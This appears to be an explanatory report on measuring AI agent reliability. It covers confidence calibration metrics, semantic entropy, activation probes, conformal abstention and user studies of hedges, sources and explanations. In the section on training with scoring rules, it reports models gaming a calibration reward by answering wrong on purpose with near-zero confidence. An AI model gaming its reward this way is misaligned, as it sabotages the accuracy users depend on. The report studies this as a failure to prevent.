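Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, because current agents are far from error-free on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with, as agents A and B were. They accept that a model capable enough never to be wrong would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could safely be certain of everything.

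The disagreement is about how accurate is accurate enough. In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan said that unsupervised high-stakes work requires between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They doubted that agents based on language models were on track to reach that level, but said they could be wrong. If the agents' reliability score kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years. The researchers expected progress to slow because they thought going from 99% to 99.9% would be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

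The newer GPT-6 Astra still had mixed results on about a quarter of the office tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues gave it. Even if a model reached the required accuracy, showing this would take about 3,000 runs without a failure for 99.9% and about 300,000 for 99.999%, by the rule of three. For the higher figure, most companies would have to rely on records from supervised use or on safeguards that limit the damage from a mistake.

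### Setting the minimum before the test

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks set minimum results, called floors, before they run the tests. A team that has already seen the results may be tempted to decide that whatever the assistant scored is good enough. The paper is a draft for comment from a group that includes a former acting head of a US bank regulator and staff of MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

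A profile describes one agent as a particular institution has set it up, including the model version, tools and access rights. It states how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls apply to it. The profile lists test results separately instead of combining them into one score. If the agent falls below a safety floor, the institution can't issue the profile, however good the agent's average performance.

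One of the paper's examples is an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime. It may read case data, draft a report and recommend a decision, but an analyst has to approve it. The floors include never inventing a fact in a report and never trying to contact a customer or file a report with the authorities. The profile lasts one month, or until the bank makes a material change to the model, the tools, the controls or the types of crime the agent covers.

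The test also covers the analysts' approvals. Testers slip harmless but wrong recommendations into the queue and count how many the analysts catch. If the bank's records show that analysts approve everything without looking, the agent has to be classified in the profile as working more independently than the bank intended.

Profiles come in three levels. At the first, the institution only compiles its own documents and settings. At the second, it runs its own tests on the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. A bank could use the cheap first level to list all its agents and save the third for the riskiest.

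How well a floor such as "no invented facts" screens out unreliable agents depends on the number of runs in the test. An agent that invents a fact in 5% of its reports has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without inventing one. If the bank allows three attempts at the test, the agent's chance of passing at least once rises to 74%. The bank should therefore fix the number of runs and attempts along with the floor. A longer test also rejects some good agents. With 300 runs and no failures allowed, an agent that invents a fact in one report out of 1,000 would fail about a quarter of the time.

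Hsu and colleagues recommend more runs where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences, but they leave how many as an open research question. They also don't yet know which changes to an agent require a full retest, or which of the measures best predict real incidents. They don't report any trials of the profiles, and they propose that institutions next agree on the vocabulary and try to write some profiles.

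## Giving each answer a confidence that matches its accuracy

A customer with an amended contract can learn from test results by type of task that the assistant gets about 15% of such contracts wrong, but not whether this contract is one of them. A separate confidence figure for each answer could help. If the assistant attached 99.9% to most dates and 60% to the others, the customer could act on the dates at 99.9% and send the rest to a lawyer. This works only if the figures match the assistant's accuracy. Researchers use three measures to check whether they do.

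### Measuring confidence

Testers calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.20 and 0. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.10, or ten percentage points.

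The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better and a perfect score is 0. The Princeton study subtracted it from 1, so higher is better there. A wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.36 at 60%. The example system scores 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by giving every answer 50% confidence.

Discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Researchers usually call this measure AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Ties count as half, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

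The table compares the example system with two others, each right 75% of the time.

| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| Says 75% for every answer | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| Says 95% for every right answer and 85% for every wrong one | 0.25 | 0.183 | 1.00 |

The system that always gives 75% confidence is like the earlier one that always gave 80%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. The system that gives either 95% or 85% is badly calibrated, but a user who knew which figure went with right answers could separate them perfectly from wrong ones. The two systems have almost equal Brier scores because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

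*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that AUROC is less useful than calibration for deployed systems because it doesn't measure whether confidence figures match actual accuracy. The objection is fair for a firm that needs to know whether an answer is 99.75% likely to be right. But a team that has time to check only ten answers in a hundred mainly needs to know which ten to check. A good ranking is enough for that, and AUROC measures ranking.

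A model can rank its answers fairly well even when its confidence estimates are far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimated its chance of resolving each. Its average estimate for 87 of them was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than if it had said 50% every time. But its estimates ranked the conjectures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71. It resolved 6 of the 26 conjectures to which it gave at least a 70% chance, and only 3 of the other 61. Nine successes are too few to measure the AUROC precisely, but the ranking would have helped a mathematician choose which proofs to read first.

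### Four methods on one model

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to estimate confidence using Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The researchers tested the methods on trivia questions, and some of them also on medical exam questions. The methods that required training were trained only on trivia.

| Method | What it needs | Trivia: ECE | Trivia: AUROC | Medical: ECE | Medical: AUROC |
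|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | A prompt | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between samples | Several runs of each question | 0.11 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Probe that reads activations | Access to the model's internals, and graded answers | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Training with a scoring rule | Further training, and graded answers | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

Asking the model to rate its own confidence is the easiest method and works with any chatbot. Llama was right on 63% of the trivia questions, but mostly rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10. A model generates this rating in the same way as the rest of its text, and ordinary training does little to make it match the model's accuracy.

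The usual way of grading models may even discourage them from expressing doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. They propose adding a stated penalty for errors. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering earns more on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

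### Agreement between repeated answers

Software can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting how many answers agree, instead of asking the model how sure it is. If seven of ten runs give the same cancellation date, the confidence is 70%. This multiplies the computation needed, and the software has to recognise when two answers mean the same thing, which is easy for dates but harder for sentences. For example, "you have until 31 March" and "notice is due by the end of March" share few words.

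Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers according to meaning. Another model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so, they go into the same cluster. If qᵢ is the share of answers in cluster i, the semantic entropy is

−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ.

Ten answers that all mean the same thing have an entropy of 0, ten split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 0.69, and ten with different meanings have an entropy of 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

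Asking a model the same question several times makes some guesses easy to catch. *Why language models hallucinate* describes a model that was asked for a researcher's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A user who asked once would have seen only a plausible date.

Agreement between runs shows how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are right. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it 98% of the time, a set of ten runs will agree unanimously about 82% of the time. A well-known fact could produce the same pattern. More runs will only confirm that the model nearly always gives this answer. Agent A, in the earlier comparison, failed the same two tasks every time, so checking whether its runs agreed would never have exposed those failures.

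Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers from four small models, then sampled 15 more answers to each question. When the samples varied, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. When all the samples repeated the error, AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54. It can drop below 0.5 because an error repeated every time has the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers vary a little.

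In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many errors that repeated across samples, or slightly more. Repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, often repeated the same wrong answer on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Students on a computer science course ran each question 50 times. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall, but its answers agreed less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong only 36% of the time.

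The questions are hard, a few may have faulty answer keys, and the study did not cover models trained to reason at length. A small check of the newer Claude Opus 4.7 on 48 questions gave a similar result, with 36% of the model's high-agreement answers wrong.

Independent runs of a model can give the same wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data on GPT-4.1. They calculated how much its wrong answers would agree if, for each question, every run drew independently from a fixed set of probabilities over the possible answers. This accounted for 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on the science questions, but 59% to 78% on competition mathematics, where the model had no list of options to choose from.

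Varying the question between runs can expose some false agreement. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions, so part of its apparent certainty depended on the options' order.

A second model can also help catch errors that the first one repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. But different models share some errors. Ding found 14 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten. Given how often each model picks each letter when it is wrong, about five matches would be expected by chance. Agreement between two companies' models therefore doesn't prove that an answer is right.

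### Reading activations before the answer

As a model processes a question, its layers compute lists of numbers called activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested whether the activations computed before a model starts writing predict whether it will succeed. They ran models on mathematics and programming problems and recorded which ones each model solved. They then trained a probe to predict success from the activations at the end of the prompt. The probe is a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

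The probes' AUROC was above 0.7 in most of the settings tested and above 0.8 in several. They usually did better than predictions based on the question's length or wording. Because the warning comes before the model answers, software can send the question to a stronger model without first paying for a bad answer. On one set of mathematics problems, routing questions this way matched the best single model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost.

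The method needs hundreds or thousands of graded examples and access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. It also worked less well when a model reasoned for longer. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One likely reason is that a model that reasons at length does much of its reasoning after the probe has read its activations. A more complex probe recovered most of the loss in this test.

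Using the model's activations, the probes predicted how hard students find a problem much more accurately than how often the model itself would solve it. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

Probes can also fail on a new subject. The probe in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' study, which also read activations, was almost perfectly calibrated on the trivia questions it was trained for. On medical questions, it was little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

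### Training with a proper scoring rule

Bani-Harouni and colleagues' own method trains the model to state better numbers. After the model answers a question, it states a confidence c and receives a reward of ln(c) if the answer is right or ln(1 − c) if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p ln(c) + (1 − p) ln(1 − c),

which is highest when c equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns −0.61 on average, while stating 99% earns −1.39, because the rare errors at 99% cost so much.

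After this training, Llama's ECE on trivia fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Its accuracy did not change, because the researchers held each answer fixed and rewarded only the confidence. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on medical questions and from 0.54 to 0.64 on common-sense questions, but ECE on the common-sense questions stayed at about 0.29. The researchers tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

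The method can go badly wrong if training also changes the answers, because a model can get a nearly perfect score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating a confidence close to zero. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they rewarded a small Qwen model with only the logarithmic rule or the Brier score. Its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions.

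Adding a reward for each right answer can stop a model from deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence, provided the reward is large enough compared with the penalty for poor calibration. If a right answer earns one point and the Brier penalty is subtracted, a model that states its true chance p of being right scores p² on average, so a better chance of being right always raises its score. If the Brier penalty counts double, the average becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model then does better on such questions by deliberately answering wrong and stating zero confidence, which scores zero.

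The experiments largely matched this calculation. On one set of reading questions, training with the doubled penalty instead of for correctness alone reduced accuracy on the hardest questions from 21% to 10%. Accuracy on easy questions fell proportionally less, from 63% to 53%. With the single penalty, accuracy hardly changed. A team that trains a model to be calibrated should therefore check its accuracy on hard questions as well as its ECE.

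### Declining to answer

A confidence figure is more useful if the system can abstain when the figure is too low. The model that knows the most may not be the best at abstaining. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model guesses wrongly when it should have abstained.

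Models also don't reliably act on the confidence they report. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers, which should have made models abstain more. The models' stated confidence remained as informative as before, but they didn't use it to decide when to abstain. Having a product's software compare the confidence with a fixed threshold is safer than leaving the decision to the model.

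A team can choose that threshold using conformal prediction, a family of methods with a mathematical guarantee. The standard version, split conformal prediction, starts with n calibration questions whose right answers are known. Each question gets a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. The team chooses an acceptable error rate α, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 questions and an α of 10%, this is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

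This set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, as when they are all drawn at random from the same source. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, but a poorer model produces larger sets. A customer who receives four possible cancellation dates can see that the answer is uncertain and that they should ask a lawyer.

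The probability in this guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples and new questions that could have been drawn. The firm that needs 99.75% must have at least 399 calibration contracts, since with fewer the set has to include every possible date. Even with 399, about 37% of possible samples would give a threshold whose true success rate is below 99.75%. Because the guarantee covers only the average, it needs fewer contracts than the rule of three, which required about 1,200 to show with 95% confidence that the assistant met the same standard.

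Free text creates another difficulty, because software can't list every possible answer. If it samples ten answers and none is right, no threshold can put the right answer into the set. Many systems therefore either return a single answer or abstain, which requires a different guarantee. The guarantee might be that the system gives wrong answers to at most 5% of all questions, including those it doesn't answer. If it answers only 100 out of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, it meets the guarantee with a rate of 4%, but 40% of the answers that users see are wrong.

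Most users need a limit on the error rate among the answers they receive. Both *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aim to provide one. This limit applies to the average error rate, so the assistant could meet a 1% limit overall while erring much more often on amended contracts.

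The guarantee also fails if customers start asking different kinds of questions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new prompts, which improved coverage in its tests. This weighting can't help with a kind of contract missing from the calibration set. The team also needs to recalibrate after a model update.

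### Forecasts of experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the weakest confidence ratings. The researchers asked 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from their descriptions. The models could not search the web, and the researchers chose experiments that appeared after March 2025 to keep the results out of the training data. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, about the same as human experts, who averaged 20%.

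Models and experts rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and rated how predictable the result was without running the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever ratings they gave. The experts were right about 5% of the time on results they considered unpredictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. A laboratory could therefore have used the experts' ratings, but not the models', to pick out a few forecasts worth acting on. The models were more accurate on the experiments that the experts considered predictable, so the experiments really did differ in difficulty, but the models' ratings didn't reflect this.

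### A misleading passage in an economics exam

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an added red herring, a passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The red herring, typically 37 words long, lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average.

Each model had also rated the difficulty of the original problems from 1 to 10, in a separate request with instructions not to solve them. The table groups the results by that rating.

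| Model's rating of the problem | Accuracy without red herring | Accuracy with red herring | Loss in points | Never solved without red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The red herrings did the most damage on problems that the models rated as easy, which a reviewer using these ratings would be least likely to check. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a model that never solves a problem can't do any worse when someone adds a red herring, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest quarter as in the easiest. When Akimitsu excluded these cases, the link between rated ease and damage weakened and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. The evidence that the ratings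 were uninformative is stronger. Even without red herrings, the models were no more accurate on the problems they rated easiest than on the next quarter.

Other warning signs would not have helped much either. The models' conclusions followed from their written reasoning about as often as before. Models without a separate reasoning mode became less accurate but slightly more likely to give the same answer in all five runs, so agreement between runs would have made some of the errors look more trustworthy.

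### Why newer models look better on some tasks

Other recent studies report large improvements. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to match anonymous answers to their authors. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of 64%, and sometimes declined to answer. But DeepSeek V4, also a newer model, had low accuracy and high confidence, and never declined.

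*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that models tested in June 2026 overestimated their accuracy by up to 29 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by 0.1 points. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

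The type of task explains much of the difference between these results and the poor ones. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was clearly overconfident in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested how well models answer questions from evidence. For answers in its top confidence range, its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Calibration also varied by task within *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but every model tested was overconfident when it predicted dates or answered yes-or-no questions about future results.

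One reason may be that models' confidence changes less from task to task than their accuracy does. A model that states about 65% on everything will look well calibrated when it is right 63% of the time and very overconfident when it is right 10% of the time. For the same reason, we can learn little about single answers from an average gap close to zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's result on anonymous authors would have been the same if it had stated 64% every time. The portrait study compared confidence on right and wrong answers, and found that even the July models were, on average, at most 12.4 points more confident when they were right.

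The tasks also differ in the information they give the model. A portrait contains whatever signs of forgery there are, but the description of an experiment leaves out the fact that decides the answer, and a red herring adds misleading information. It seems reasonable to expect worse calibration in the last two cases, though none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

A team therefore has to measure calibration on its own tasks, and can then correct it. If the contract assistant reports 98% confidence and is right on 82% of those contracts, the software can display 82% instead. This correction reduces the ECE but leaves AUROC unchanged, as long as the answers stay in the same order of confidence. The firm that needs 99.75% would then know not to act on any of those dates without a lawyer, but it still wouldn't know which 18% were wrong.

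## Helping users rely on the right answers

A contract assistant that displays 82% instead of 98% gives customers better information, but this only helps if they act on it. Researchers have tried many ways of presenting an AI's answers so that people accept the right ones and question the wrong ones. Some designs have worked, but others made people reject right answers too, or changed how they felt about the AI without improving their decisions.

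### Measuring appropriate reliance

Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a user accepts every answer. After the developer adds a warning, the user rejects 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 20 of the 80 right ones. Acceptance of wrong answers has fallen from 100% to 50%, but acceptance of right answers has also fallen, from 100% to 75%. Researchers need to measure the two rates separately, because the first alone would make the warning look successful.

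The two rates together determine how accurate the user is. If the AI is right with probability a, and people accept right answers at rate r and wrong ones at rate w, their accuracy on yes-or-no questions is

ar + (1 − a)(1 − w).

In the example, the warning lowers the user's accuracy from 80% to 70%. If the user would get 60% right without help, the user and the AI together do better than the user alone but worse than the AI alone. Many designs that seem to help also leave users less accurate than the AI alone.

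A user who gives the same answer as the AI might have given it anyway. Most researchers therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It allows two more precise measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. But few people write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot, and doing so may make them more critical than usual.

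Trust questionnaires can't replace these counts because they produce one rating for the whole system. Two users could both rate their trust at four out of five even if one catches most of the errors and the other catches none.

### Hedged wording

The simplest way to warn users is to put the doubt into words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web. Some worked without AI, and the rest also saw answers from a fictitious AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

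| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased accuracy. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. But even the group with first-person hedges did no better than the people without AI, who mostly searched the web and finished each question about half a minute sooner.

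The hedges seem to have made people warier of all the AI's answers, including those without a hedge. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%). Such wariness helps when the AI is wrong half the time, but it could make people reject many correct answers from an AI that is usually right.

The trust questionnaire did not detect the change in behaviour. The first-person group rated the AI almost as trustworthy (3.86 out of 5) as the group without hedges did (3.90). But the first-person group was less willing to use the AI (2.91 against 3.25), so a company whose product often hedges may lose customers to one whose product doesn't.

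A hedge should help users more if it appears mainly on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of people guiding an AI through a puzzle. The guide described a piece, and the AI (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) picked one of 24 similar pieces and placed it where the guide couldn't see it. Then 210 other people took the guide's place, read the AI's messages and chose whether to accept each move. Only 36% of the moves were right.

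| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges when the model reported high uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message plus a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

The original messages often just repeated the guide's words, and people who read them accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description of the chosen piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and hardly changed acceptance of right ones. Adding hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge, which no product can do.

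When the hedges followed the model's own reported uncertainty, people's acceptance of wrong moves was 7 points lower than with the description alone, but their acceptance of right moves was 18 points lower. This was a hard test, because the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong on these moves (an AUROC of 0.50, against 0.65 on the full set of recordings). A more informative signal might have helped. A team should measure how well its signal identifies errors before using it to trigger warnings. A plain description of what the AI has done doesn't need such a signal.

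### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for an answer, and many now link to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both features with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult two-option questions, and a fictitious language model answered half of them correctly. The researchers varied whether the model's response included an explanation, three links, both or neither.

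The last two columns below apply the accuracy formula to these results, first for an AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and then for one that is right 90% of the time.

| Response | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
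| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a designer wants. When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

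The best design depends on how accurate the AI is. Sources alone did best with the AI in the experiment, but the combination would do better with an AI that is right 90% of the time, because persuading people to accept right answers matters more. Even then, people would do worse than if they accepted every answer. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, but they would probably come to accept more of its answers.

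Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link to a source. When people did click, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 when they didn't, and they were right on 37% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 24%. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain all of this difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot's links.

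Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 70% of these responses, compared with 83% of the wrong responses whose explanations were consistent. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also reject a right answer because of a contradiction in its explanation.

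An explanation can also be clear and persuasive without describing how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) therefore distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model's process from how sensible it seems to readers and how much it helps them. Sun's work on automated fact-checking includes a method for explaining where a model's uncertainty comes from. Such an explanation could point readers to two conflicting pieces of evidence, which a confidence figure can't do.

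### Several answers at once

Showing several answers to the same question side by side makes a model's non-determinism visible. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tried this with 19 people at a university, most of them graduate students, in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*. Each person considered one question, such as who invented the light bulb or whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. They saw one GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour.

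The number of answers had no significant effect on ratings of workload, trust or how human the system seemed. With only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it didn't measure whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

In the interviews, people interpreted the same display very differently. One participant, after seeing conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another took varied answers about the light bulb as a sign that the model was knowledgeable, and a third thought variation made it more like a person. Agreement between answers reassured people, and one participant would not have checked Google after getting the same main answer every time. Skipping that check would be a mistake whenever a model repeats an error in every run.

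A larger experiment, with 252 participants from the United States and Britain, tested behaviour as well as opinions. Participants first guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three AI-generated passages, each of which gave either the right answer (the United Kingdom) or a wrong one (Germany). People who read contradictory passages thought the AI was less capable. Contradictions also slightly improved their answers to questions about the content when they read two passages, but had no significant effect when they read three.

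Of the 57 people whose first guess differed from the answer in all their passages, 54 (95%) switched to the AI's answer, including 18 of the 19 who had been right at first. When three passages split two to one, only 38 of 54 people (70%) switched to the majority answer. They were about equally likely to switch whether the majority was right (27 of 38, or 71%) or wrong (11 of 16, or 69%). The disagreement made people more cautious but not better at telling which passages to believe. This caution would still be useful if a model's answers conflict more often on questions it tends to get wrong.

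### Different support for different tasks

Confidence figures take much less time to read than ten answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared confidence figures with explanations on two kinds of problem. The participants were students who earned money for each right answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation, so the explanation made them more confident without making them more accurate.

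A second experiment split 100 students into groups that got different kinds of support on puzzles where the AI was right 60% of the time. Students without AI got 25% right, and those with AI got between 54% and 61%. Students shown explanations, heatmaps of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or probabilities for each option did not do significantly better than those shown only the AI's answer.

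The results were very different for 80 students who answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time.

| Support | Agreed when AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
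| With the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones, and only students who saw explanations did better than the AI alone. One plausible reason is that everything needed to check an argument is on the page, so a reader can find the step that doesn't follow. A reader who doesn't know whether a medical claim is true can't check it that way. Showing students the AI's probabilities helped little, perhaps because the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. But each group had only 20 students, and the two experiments used different AI models, so the type of problem may not be the only reason their results differed.

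Experienced quiz players made much better use of AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which nine teams chose AI partners from a pool of 16 agents. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence figures, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right about 40% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59% of the time. Their final answers were right 82% of the time, slightly above the 78% they would have scored by always choosing a correct agent's answer when there was one.

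The confidence figures had little to do with this success. Players were right only 52% of the time when they visibly relied on the figures to revise an answer. The agents came from different developers, so 90% confidence from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another. Players mostly went by whether the two agents agreed. This usually worked, but when one agent shared the team's wrong answer and the other was right, teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

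The players had several advantages over ordinary users. They knew the game well, could watch how each agent performed, and faced questions written to combine tasks that people find hard with tasks that AI finds hard. When the agents disagreed and one was right, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

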